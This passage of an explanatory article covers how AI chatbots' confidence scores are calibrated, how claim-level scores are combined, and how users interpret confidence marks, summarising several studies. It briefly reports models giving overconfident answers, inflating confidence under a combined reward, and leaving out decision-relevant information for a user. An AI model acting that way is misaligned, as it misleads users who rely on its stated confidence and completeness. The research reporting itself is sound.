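The chatbot has not become worse, but the confidence it shows is now 18 points too high. Group calibration solves this problem. If the chatbot shows 66% for doses and 96% for everyday facts, both numbers stay correct however many questions of each kind people ask.

Group calibration does not help when the questions within a group change. The test questions may have concerned common medicines for adults, while many users ask about children or about a drug approved last month. The test may also have used neat exam questions, while users leave out details or misspell the drug's name. These users' questions still belong to the dose group, but the 66% comes from different kinds of questions. Detommaso and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only questions distributed like those in the calibration set, and not questions designed to fool the model.

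Language is one such difference. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that calibration differs systematically between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. A developer who tests only in English therefore has little evidence about calibration for users who write in Turkish or Swahili.

Training a model to give calibrated numbers doesn't remove the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model trained with RLCR, the reward for calibrated confidence from the previous section. The model's average confidence was 23.0 points too high on a set of hard math problems and 52.4 points too high on NQOpen, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. On an easier math set, it was underconfident. An extra training stage before RLCR reduced the calibration error on NQOpen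 to 30.9 points, which is still too large for the model's stated confidence to be a reliable guide.

A correction that works well on one test can make calibration worse on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared methods that learn a correction from one set of questions and apply it to another. When the language changed, the best method had an average calibration error of 8 points, compared with 14 for uncorrected token probabilities. But one variant of that method, which did well on questions like those it had learned from, did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when it learned from one set of math problems and was applied to another.

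How much a developer can repair depends on whether right answers still tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If they do, as with the mathematical conjectures, the developer can use a new set of graded answers to bring the scores down to a realistic level. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that when the models moved to much harder biomedical questions, their scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, which recalibration can't repair.

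Even the tools a system can use matter. In the test with laboratory images, Claude Opus 5 answered 24% of the questions correctly by looking at the image, and about 65% when it could also write programs to enlarge and measure parts of it. Lau and colleagues recorded confidence only without these tools, so their finding about high ratings doesn't show how far to trust a system that has the tools.

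### How narrow a group can be

A user asking about a child's dose of an antibiotic would like a figure for exactly such questions, in the spirit of Reichenbach's rule, but few graded answers may concern them. If a share p of n answers were right, the range that luck can easily explain is roughly:

p ± 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 66% figure for the 200 dose answers has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If the developer divides the answers into ten types of medicine with 20 answers each, the margin for each type grows to about 21 points. The chatbot could then score 85% on antibiotics and 50% on heart medicines even if it were equally good at both.

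Manggala and colleagues calculated how many graded answers a developer needs for a guarantee that holds in every bin of every group at once. To keep each displayed number within 10 points of the truth, a bin needs about 300 answers when the calibration set has 1,000 in total, and about 500 when it has 20,000. The number rises because with more bins, at least one is more likely to be badly wrong. Five confidence levels in each of 20 groups make 100 bins, which require at least 50,000 graded answers. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer answers are often enough.

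Using a language model to grade the answers is cheaper, but its mistakes add to the error. If those mistakes can shift a bin's share of right answers by 10 points, keeping the displayed number within 15 points takes more than 1,000 answers per bin, compared with about 250 with perfect grading.

According to Roth and Tolbert, the amount of data that multicalibration requires grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group becomes rarer. If one question in 1,000 concerns children's doses, a developer who samples at random has to grade about 300,000 answers to find 300 of them. Collecting such questions on purpose requires much less grading, but somebody first has to decide that they matter.

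An estimate for a small group can also draw on data from a larger one, as in the variant with curves. If 10 of 20 antibiotic answers were right, the raw figure is 50%, but the 66% for doses in general suggests that bad luck explains part of the difference. A sensible estimate lies between the two. This assumes that the chatbot gets antibiotic doses wrong about as often as it does other doses, and 20 answers are too few to test that.

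## Does the 90% cover the whole answer or each claim?

The examples in the previous section counted each answer about a dose as either right or wrong. But the medicine answer from the first section makes ten claims, some of which could be true and others false. The number of errors a user should expect depends on whether the 90% applies to the whole answer or to each claim.

Suppose that each claim has a 90% probability of being true and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes mistakes in the others neither more nor less likely. The probability that all ten claims are true is then:

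0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The user has a 39% chance of reading exactly one false claim and a 26% chance of reading more than one.

If the 90% applies to a whole answer containing ten claims, each claim has to be much more reliable than 90%. If errors are independent, each needs about a 99% chance of being correct, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

The 90% could also be the expected share of claims that are true. In an answer with ten claims, the user should then expect one error, as with 90% per claim, but some claims may be more reliable than others. For example, nine claims could be certainly right and the tenth, about the maximum dose, certainly wrong.

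| What the 90% covers | Probability of each claim | Probability that all ten are true | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim, independent errors | 90% | 35% | 1 |
| Whole answer, independent errors | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Share of the answer | 90% on average | 0% to 90% | 1 |

### Errors that come together

Errors need not be independent. In the first section's test of 100 answers, 100 false claims could leave no answer entirely true or 90, depending on whether they were spread out or bunched together. Those are the two extremes. For n claims that each have probability p:

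1 − n(1 − p) ≤ P(all claims true) ≤ p

The upper limit holds because a whole answer can't be more likely to be true than any one of its claims. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of each claim's chance of error. For ten claims at 90% each, that sum is 100%, so the chance that the whole answer is true can be anything from 0% to 90%. At 99% each, the sum is only 10%, so a developer who achieves 99% per claim can promise at least 90% for a ten-claim answer without knowing how the errors are related.

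A combination of two events can't be more likely than either event alone, and language models' probability estimates mostly stay within this limit. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how often models exceed it. In English, three of five models never did, and the worst, Mistral Large, did in 10% of tests.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in a few answers. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) split the answers of 18 AI agents to 230 financial questions into claims and checked each one. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 32 claims, and the checker failed to confirm 1.4% of its claims overall. If unconfirmed claims occurred independently, about 36% of its answers would have contained at least one, but only 13.5% did. The 10% of answers with the most unconfirmed claims contained 92% of all the unconfirmed claims.

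Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. *AgenticFinBench* includes the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in different software:

| Software | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 42 | 0.92% | 27% |
| Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 42% |

"False" here means the agent found no support for the claim and outside evidence contradicted it. Pi looks better when scored on individual claims and worse when scored on whole answers. If errors were independent, each claim in a 127-claim answer would need about a 99.9% chance of being true for the whole answer to have a 90% chance of being entirely true.

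Errors may cluster because an early mistake leads to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found little sign of this, since a false claim hardly changed the chance that the following claims in the same answer were false. But the method compares each claim with the average for its own answer, so it can't detect whether some answers have many more errors than others. If a model has little information about an obscure company, it could make mistakes throughout an answer without any of them causing the next.

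### Scoring each claim

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe methods for long answers as a sequence of splitting, scoring and combining. With calibration added, a developer goes through five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "it" with the name of the medicine.
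2. Give each claim a score, for example by measuring how many repeated answers support it.
3. For a calibration set, check each claim against evidence and mark it true or false.
4. Adjust the scores to match the results.
5. Combine the scores if the display needs a single number.

Sampling agreement can be used for long answers if each claim is scored separately. The chatbot answers the medicine question ten more times, and a second language model estimates whether each of the ten lists supports a given claim. The claim's score is the average of these estimates.

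If eight of the ten lists give the same maximum dose and two give another, the more common dose scores about 80%. If only three lists mention how to store the medicine, the storage advice scores about 30%, even if nothing contradicts it. A low score may therefore mean that the model is unsure, or only that it seldom mentions the point. A developer could instead count the lists that do not contradict a claim, which would give the storage advice about 100%. Bouchard and colleagues found that counting support worked as well as or better than more complicated methods, and that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

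But repeated answers often share an error. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 99 trivia questions and then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them every time. Agreement among a model's answers was worse than its stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement scored 0.77 and 0.79 for the two models, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

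Asking different models doesn't necessarily help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. Different models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction, so 30 of their answers together gave less information than two independent answers would.

### Combining the scores

Two common ways to combine claim scores into one number are to take the mean or the minimum. A third is to multiply them, which assumes that errors are independent. The table compares two answers using calibrated scores. In one, every claim has a score of 90%. In the other, nine claims have 96% and the claim about the maximum dose has 36%.

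| Combined score | Ten claims at 90% | Nine at 96%, dose at 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum | 90% | 36% |
| Product | 35% | 25% |

The mean is the expected share of true claims. It is the same for both answers, so it hides the doubtful dose.

A low minimum, meaning the lowest confidence in any claim, shows that at least one claim is doubtful but not how many are. An answer with one claim at 60% and the rest higher gets the same score as an answer with ten claims at 60%. The probability that every claim is true can also be lower than the minimum, though never higher, so a minimum of 90% doesn't mean that the whole answer is 90% likely to be right.

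The product does estimate that probability, but it will usually be too low when errors cluster.

### Two studies of claim-level confidence

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested the approach on older models. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim then got a score:

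confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × rating

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. The rating comes from a confidence level expressed in words or, for open models, from token probabilities. The weight α, between 0 and 1, was chosen separately for each model where possible.

They used questions from TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table compares their method with temperature scaling, a standard correction, applied to the token probabilities of whole answers. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

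| Model | Trivia: whole answer | Trivia: claims | Misconceptions: whole answer | Misconceptions: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.6 | 11.8 | 41.2 |

Abbasli and colleagues conclude that claim-level scoring with calibration reduces the error on factual questions. This holds against a corrected whole-answer score only for GPT-4o on trivia. Even there, the claim scores were only moderately good at separating right from wrong (0.62), and worse than the uncorrected whole-answer scores (0.77). Trivia is also a weak test of the method, because its answers contained only three to five claims on average.

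On the misconceptions, GPT-4o gave high ratings to false claims it had made itself, even when it scored them one at a time. A method in which one model cross-examines another had an error of only 11.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. Its error was 6.6 points for claims and 32.5 points for its stated confidence in whole answers.

Meyer and colleagues studied longer text by having DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each one. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the stated confidence. After corrections by hand, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted, and Wikipedia did not settle the other 12.

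Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. A reader who checked every claim marked below 90% would have caught four of the five errors. Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a false claim can be given high confidence even when each claim is rated separately.

### Training models to score their own text

Generating and comparing repeated answers is slow, so Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Their method, LoVeC, uses reinforcement learning. For each sentence, a fact-checking model supplies an accuracy f between 0 and 1, and the training program compares it with the confidence c:

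penalty = −[f × log(c) + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)]

The penalty is lowest when c equals f. If the checker rates a sentence as half accurate, writing 5 out of 10 gives a penalty of 0.69, while writing 9 gives 1.20. The model should therefore write 5 even if the sentence certainly contains an error. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the estimated probability that the sentence is correct, but this training also rewards the model for measuring how much of the sentence is correct, so a single sentence's score has the same ambiguity as a whole answer's.

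On biographies, which were not in the training data, one version of LoVeC had a calibration error of 4.2 points, compared with 29.5 for LUQ, a method based on repeated answers. But the two ranked sentences by accuracy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.64. LoVeC's advantage was mainly that its confidence scores were closer to the sentences' actual accuracy, which recalibration might also achieve for LUQ. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster.

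*Think Through Uncertainty* presents CURE, which trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each before writing the answer. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to produce relevant claims that someone can check.
2. It learns from pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different confidence scores, where the preferred output has scores closer to the truth.
3. It learns to make more accurate claims, while the training program leaves the confidence scores out of the reward.

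In the third stage, a true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true.

Accuracy and calibration are trained in separate stages because training them together failed. When one reward covered both, about 95% of the confidence scores rose above 90%, because high confidence was usually rewarded as most claims became true. Each reward also applied to a whole output, and the outputs made different claims, so differences in accuracy obscured differences in calibration.

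CURE raised the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the calibration error also rose, from 12.4 to 18.9 points. The paper attributes the original model's lower error to its uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. On a broader set of questions, CURE raised the model's score for telling true claims from false ones from 0.54 to 0.67, which is still far from reliable.

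### Removing doubtful claims

CURE can also leave out claims below a chosen confidence, so a larger share of the remaining claims is true but the answer covers less. A related method, conformal factuality, sets the cutoff to meet a promised confidence level for the whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced it in 2024, according to the summary in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026).

Suppose a developer has checked every claim in 99 answers. For each answer, the developer notes the highest score that any false claim received, then sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest. The 90th is the cutoff. If it is 0.84, the system removes every claim that scores 0.84 or less from each new answer. If a new answer is of the same kind as the 99, the remaining text has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

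*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the whole-answer reading for its 90% and 95% targets. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers answers about images, instead limits the expected share of false claims. With a 10% limit, every ten-claim answer could contain one error. Two products could therefore both advertise "90% factuality" but offer very different guarantees.

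An answer with no claims left satisfies either promise, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) explicitly counts such an answer as fully supported. A user therefore needs to know how much the system removed as well as how reliable the rest is.

### How finely to split

Medical claims often depend on conditions, and *MedScore* (2025) describes how splitting a sentence too finely can drop them and change its meaning. For example, "Adults with healthy kidneys can take four tablets a day" may be true, but dropping "with healthy kidneys" makes it dangerous for some. In Abbasli and colleagues' own check of 50 examples, extraction errors affected roughly one claim in ten.

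The way software splits an answer into claims also changes the mean, even though the answer stays the same. If nine of ten claims are true, the share is 90%. If the software splits one of the true claims into four that say nearly the same thing, 12 of 13 are true, or 92%. If it does this to the false claim instead, only 9 of 13 are true, or 69%.

Larger units avoid some of these problems but mix true and false statements. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal, because very short claims lose context and longer ones are no longer minimal.

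Some claims also depend on others. If the chatbot gets the maximum single dose wrong and calculates the daily maximum from it, that one mistake makes both claims false. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) records which sets of claims together imply another. *AgenticFinBench* deducts points only once for errors with the same cause. That makes sense for grading an agent, but a user who reads only the daily maximum still needs a warning beside it.

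### Important claims and missing ones

An average gives the maximum dose and the storage advice equal weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They had a language model remove or falsify the most important piece of information in long responses to questions with one main answer, such as how many planets there are.

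| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Supported claims among the vital ones |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 72.8% |
| Key information removed | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Key information falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% |

Falsifying the main answer lowered the ordinary score by only six points. Counting only the vital claims made the error much easier to see, but that requires deciding which claims are vital. Wanner and colleagues used a language model for this, and they note that for open-ended requests, such as a biography, it is unclear which facts matter most.

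Neither score reflected the missing information, because an omitted claim has no score. Omitting a claim can even raise the average. In the earlier example, deleting the maximum dose, which scored 36%, raises the mean from 90% to 96%. A system that leaves out doubtful claims may therefore look more reliable after dropping the claim the user asked about.

Chatbots also leave out important information for other reasons. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had stored notes describing the user as anxious and fond of short answers. The user also asked them to keep it simple. In 68% of its answers, a Gemini model left out information that could change the user's decision. Telling the model never to omit such information reduced the rate only to 58%, though it then usually indicated that something was missing. When the model first listed what the user must know, without seeing the notes,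 the rate fell to 44%. To detect omissions, a checker needs a list of what the answer should contain.

People's overall judgments can miss errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), reviewers rated medical answers as a whole and also marked sections that contained errors. Most answers with the highest accuracy rating had at least one section marked as wrong.

### Errors by the checker

Measuring claim-level calibration reliably depends on labeling the claims accurately. In the biographies, Claude Sonnet 5 initially marked 20 claims as contradicted, and Meyer and colleagues overturned 15 of those judgments. They checked only the claims marked as contradicted, so any false claims that Sonnet had marked as supported would have stayed that way in the results.

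In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims about heart disease that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong, all in small details that can still matter, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline gives 170. The paper estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. At that rate, an answer with ten accepted claims would be entirely right only about 72% of the time if errors were independent.

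A second AI judge helps find the mistakes. In the same study, 27.3% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. But adding more judges has limited value, because they share errors just as repeated answers do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

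### When one score is enough

Sometimes the user needs a single score. Suppose a parent asks how many millilitres of a syrup to give a child. The chatbot multiplies the child's weight by the dose per kilogram, then divides by the strength of the syrup. If it gets only the division wrong, most of its claims are true, but the volume is wrong. The useful score is the chatbot's confidence that the final volume is correct, because an average over the steps would give false reassurance.

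Abbasli and colleagues found a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. When they split its reasoning into claims, many intermediate steps got poorly calibrated scores, and averaging those scores obscured the confidence in the result. They recommend scoring only the final answer. They also suggest using a whole-answer score that takes less computation for simple questions, since their claim-level method needs about six model calls and a plain answer needs one.

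A developer should measure the reliability of the final result directly, because some errors in the steps affect it more than others. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested models on insurance claims, where the final result is a decision. GPT-5.6 Sol's decision was wrong 42% of the time when it misjudged the event or its cause, and 63% of the time when it misjudged whether the contract and the claim were eligible.

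## How do users read an AI system's confidence?

Users disagree about whether a 90% mark applies to the whole answer or gives the share of its claims that are true, and the two readings lead to different expectations. In 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about AI confidence, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and already used AI chatbots regularly.

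### Eight interviews

In hour-long sessions, the interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at pictures of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. One reply was marked as high confidence and the next as low. The marks came in four styles, including the words "high" and "low", the percentages 85% and 30%, and sentences such as "reliable sources agree".

All eight participants thought it was important to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One 17-year-old thought it meant "100% accurate to what the source said". A 23-year-old thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

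A user who takes "85% confident" to mean "already verified" has no reason to open the medicine's leaflet. Warren and colleagues expect such a user to check less than one who takes it to mean an 85% chance of being correct.

Several people switched between readings during the interview, apparently without noticing. They may not have had a settled view of what the number meant until someone asked.

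Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to words, because percentages seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of what it represents or how the system calculated it. Both views make sense, since "85%" is an exact figure but doesn't show what it is a percentage of.

They also found a low mark on a right answer merely confusing, but were much less forgiving of a high mark on a wrong one. The 17-year-old would be "very mad" about a high mark on a wrong answer and would probably stop using AI.

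### What users say they do

The survey asked 1,000 adults in May 2025 how they check what chatbots tell them. Almost 95% said they verified responses some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 always did. About 81% remembered getting false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, although most of them said this happened only sometimes or rarely.

Of the seven checks in the survey, the most common were searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources, and reading what other people had said about the topic. The two least common were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots.

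Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same about everyday matters such as recipes. People may want a warning without thinking to ask for one, or they may doubt that a chatbot can rate its own confidence. The survey included no questions about their reasons or what they thought a rating would mean.

### An experiment with 5,151 people

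In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each participant one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the versions gave a wrong answer, such as a starting labetalol dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

There were six display conditions:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
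- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- a more prominent bubble with the high or low label
- icons showing the sources
- source icons together with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1, "completely inaccurate", to 5, "completely accurate". Among those who saw any confidence mark, the average rating was 3.77 with a high mark and 3.62 with a low one. The effect did not differ significantly between the four styles. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so a high mark and a right answer each raised ratings by only about 0.15 points.

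The ratings of answers with low marks are more puzzling. On average, participants rated these answers closer to 4 ("mostly accurate") than to 3 ("partially accurate"). A participant who thought only 30% of an answer was accurate should have chosen 2 ("mostly inaccurate"), and one who thought the answer had a 30% chance of being right should also have had serious doubts. Participants may have overlooked the mark, disbelieved it, or taken it to mean something else, but the experiment did not record how each person interpreted it.

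Initial trust was also lowest when confidence was shown as a percentage, even though most interviewees had preferred numbers. It was significantly lower than with the small high or low labels, but the difference was small.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between the six conditions. It rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the mark had been high and by 0.41 when it had been low. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when a wrong answer had been given a high mark, which fits the interviewees' reaction.

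They also suggest that confidence marks worked less well for medical questions. Medical answers did get lower ratings overall, but the effect of a high mark on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

The experiment probably understates how much people use confidence marks in real life. Participants looked at a picture of somebody else's conversation and had nothing to decide, so they had little reason to think about the number. The experiment does show that putting "30%" under an answer isn't enough to make most people doubt it.

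### Misreading or distrust

A user who seems to ignore a "90% confident" mark may have misread it, or may have understood it but not believed it. Suppose four users see the mark under the medicine answer with ten claims, and someone asks each user how likely all ten claims are to be true.

| User | Takes the 90% to cover | Believes the number? | Chance that all ten claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
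| Ana | The whole answer | Yes | 90% |
| Ben | The whole answer | No, thinks the chatbot overconfident | 35% |
| Carla | Each claim, with independent errors | Yes | 35% |
| Dan | The share of true claims | Yes | 0% |

Ben and Carla give the same reply for different reasons. If the developer intended Ana's reading, a clearer label would help Carla and Dan, but Ben would need evidence that the chatbot's 90% answers are usually right. To tell Ben and Carla apart, researchers would have to ask both what they think the number covers and how likely they think the answer is to be right. Researchers who run experiments on trust in AI confidence usually ask only the second question, or just record whether people follow the advice.

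Users also have trouble judging an AI system's confidence from its words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a chatbot's answer was right. They saw the answer and usually an explanation, but no confidence score. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

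In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the estimates were more accurate. People went along with the model's answers 82% of the time. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they rarely knew enough to correct the model.

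The study didn't show participants a percentage, so it doesn't test how people interpret one. What they were estimating was clear, because each question concerned one answer that was either right or wrong. But a person who estimates 70% after reading "I am sure" might think "sure" means 70%, or might think it means 95% and discount it.

### Explaining the number first

One way to reduce misreading is to tell people what the score means. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports an experiment that did this with 1,224 people. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and its confidence score, with an explanation that the score was the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction was correct. After seeing these, they could change their own prediction.

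Each participant made 40 predictions. Some saw only confidence scores between 50% and 80%, and others saw only scores between 80% and 100%. They also read that the model had been right either 60% or 90% of the time in an earlier test. Halfway through, they learned that it had been right on either 55% or 95% of their first 20 cases.

The table shows how much each piece of information mattered in the second half. Each figure is the difference between the high and low groups, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

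| Effect on | Confidence score | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy on the first 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's prediction | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust in the model | no clear effect | 0.10, uncertain | 0.77 |

In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, higher confidence made people think a prediction was more likely to be right, but it didn't make them more willing to change their own answer to match it. The model's record of accuracy affected both. The researchers suggest that people regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. That would mean they distrust the model's confidence, which is often sensible. Someone who has just learned that a model was right 55% of the time, for example, should discount its confidence scores above 80%.

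Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve distrust, is that people switch only when their belief in the model's prediction passes some threshold. In the first half, among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, higher confidence raised belief by 7.2 percentage points on average. Someone who switches only above 70% would not switch after a rise from 55% to 62%. The real effect on belief may also be smaller than the measured one, because participants reported their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's score and may have used that score as a starting point.

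Of the experiments on trust, Rechkemmer and Yin's does the most to rule out misreading, because its explanation included the target event. But they did not measure what participants took the score to mean.

### Trust in the score and trust in the answers

Users may also distrust an AI's percentages while thinking its answers are good, or they may distrust both. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured trust in the answers and trust in the percentages separately. Their participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, then saw an AI's suggestion with a percentage and could change their guess. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

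In the first experiment, 126 people worked without being told how often the AI was right.

| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in the participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, too low | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, correct | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, too high | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People followed the more confident AI more often, even though it was no more accurate. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognized that its confidence was off, and most thought it was about right. Random guessing among the three possible answers would have produced about 33%. Participants may not have been careless, since they weren't told which suggestions were right and so had nothing to compare the AI's stated confidence with.

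In the second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was over- or underconfident and received feedback during a practice phase. About three quarters then recognized the problem. Their trust in the confidence scores fell, as it should have, but so did their trust in the AI's predictions, which were still right 70% of the time. In the group with correct confidence scores, the same feedback did not significantly lower trust, so the drop in trust seems to come from learning that the scores were wrong.

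After the warning, the overconfident AI misled fewer users, but users also rejected more of its correct suggestions, and their overall results did not improve. Telling users that a chatbot is right only 80% of the time when it says it is 90% confident may therefore make them doubt its answers too much.

Li and colleagues separate distrust of the score from distrust of the answers, but they don't separate either from misreading the score. Their task allowed fewer misreadings, because each suggestion was a single city and the percentage couldn't refer to a share of its parts. Participants could still have taken it to describe, for instance, how closely the photo resembled others of that city.

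### Following the confidence

Other experiments mainly measure how well people do with an AI's help. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right half the time and came with high, medium or low confidence. It raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, but by only 2 points where this was reversed.

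So people act on an AI system's confidence, and misleading confidence hurts them. The size of the effect is less certain, because each puzzle came with the same advice for every participant, and the puzzles in the two sets may have differed in other ways.

Fregosi and colleagues used words because people may interpret percentages inconsistently. They note that one earlier study counted 75% as high confidence and another as medium. People can disagree about whether 75% is high even when they agree on what it refers to. *Is a score enough?* makes a similar argument about AI scores for medical images. Without guidance, each radiologist will give a score their own meaning, so one may think a 2 or 3 usually justifies a biopsy while another thinks it doesn't.

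People can also find probabilities clear without making good use of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's answer, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, the group that saw a probability for every option got 60.5% right, not significantly more than the group that saw only the AI's answer. They rated the display's clarity 4.4 out of 5 on average, higher than the groups that saw explanations rated theirs.

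These people could have made better use of the probabilities. A simple rule, accepting the AI's answer when its first choice was well ahead of its second and keeping their own otherwise, would have raised their accuracy to 69.5%. Cohen and colleagues worked this out after the experiment, so the figure may overstate how well the rule works. On questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 72.5% for those who saw written explanations from ChatGPT-5.

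Neither experiment shows whether people misread the confidence score or distrusted it. Someone who kept a wrong answer despite a high score might have misunderstood the score, doubted it, or been sure of their own reasoning.

### Confident accusations

One experiment seems to show that high confidence can make people trust an AI less. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true or deceptive. Participants saw the verdict of an invented AI lie detector on a slider from −50 (confident the account was deceptive) to +50 (confident it was true), and gave their own verdict on an identical slider. They also saw the AI's overall accuracy, which was 54% for one group and 89% for the other.

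Loconte and colleagues found that participants moved further from the accurate AI's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it made an accusation. The researchers had expected the opposite. Participants followed the AI that was 89% accurate more closely than the one that was 54% accurate, but they still judged less accurately than it did alone. On the usual scale for telling true from false, the more accurate AI scored 0.90 by itself, and people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76.

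The slider makes the effect of confidence hard to interpret. A participant who ignored the AI and always chose +20, for "probably true", would be 25 points away from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points away from a confident one at −45, even though the AI's confidence had no effect on the choice. For verdicts of truth at +5 and +45, the distances would be only 15 and 25 points. Participants clearly did use the AI's verdicts, but if they gave those verdicts only partial weight and tended to believe people, the results would look much like those in the experiment.

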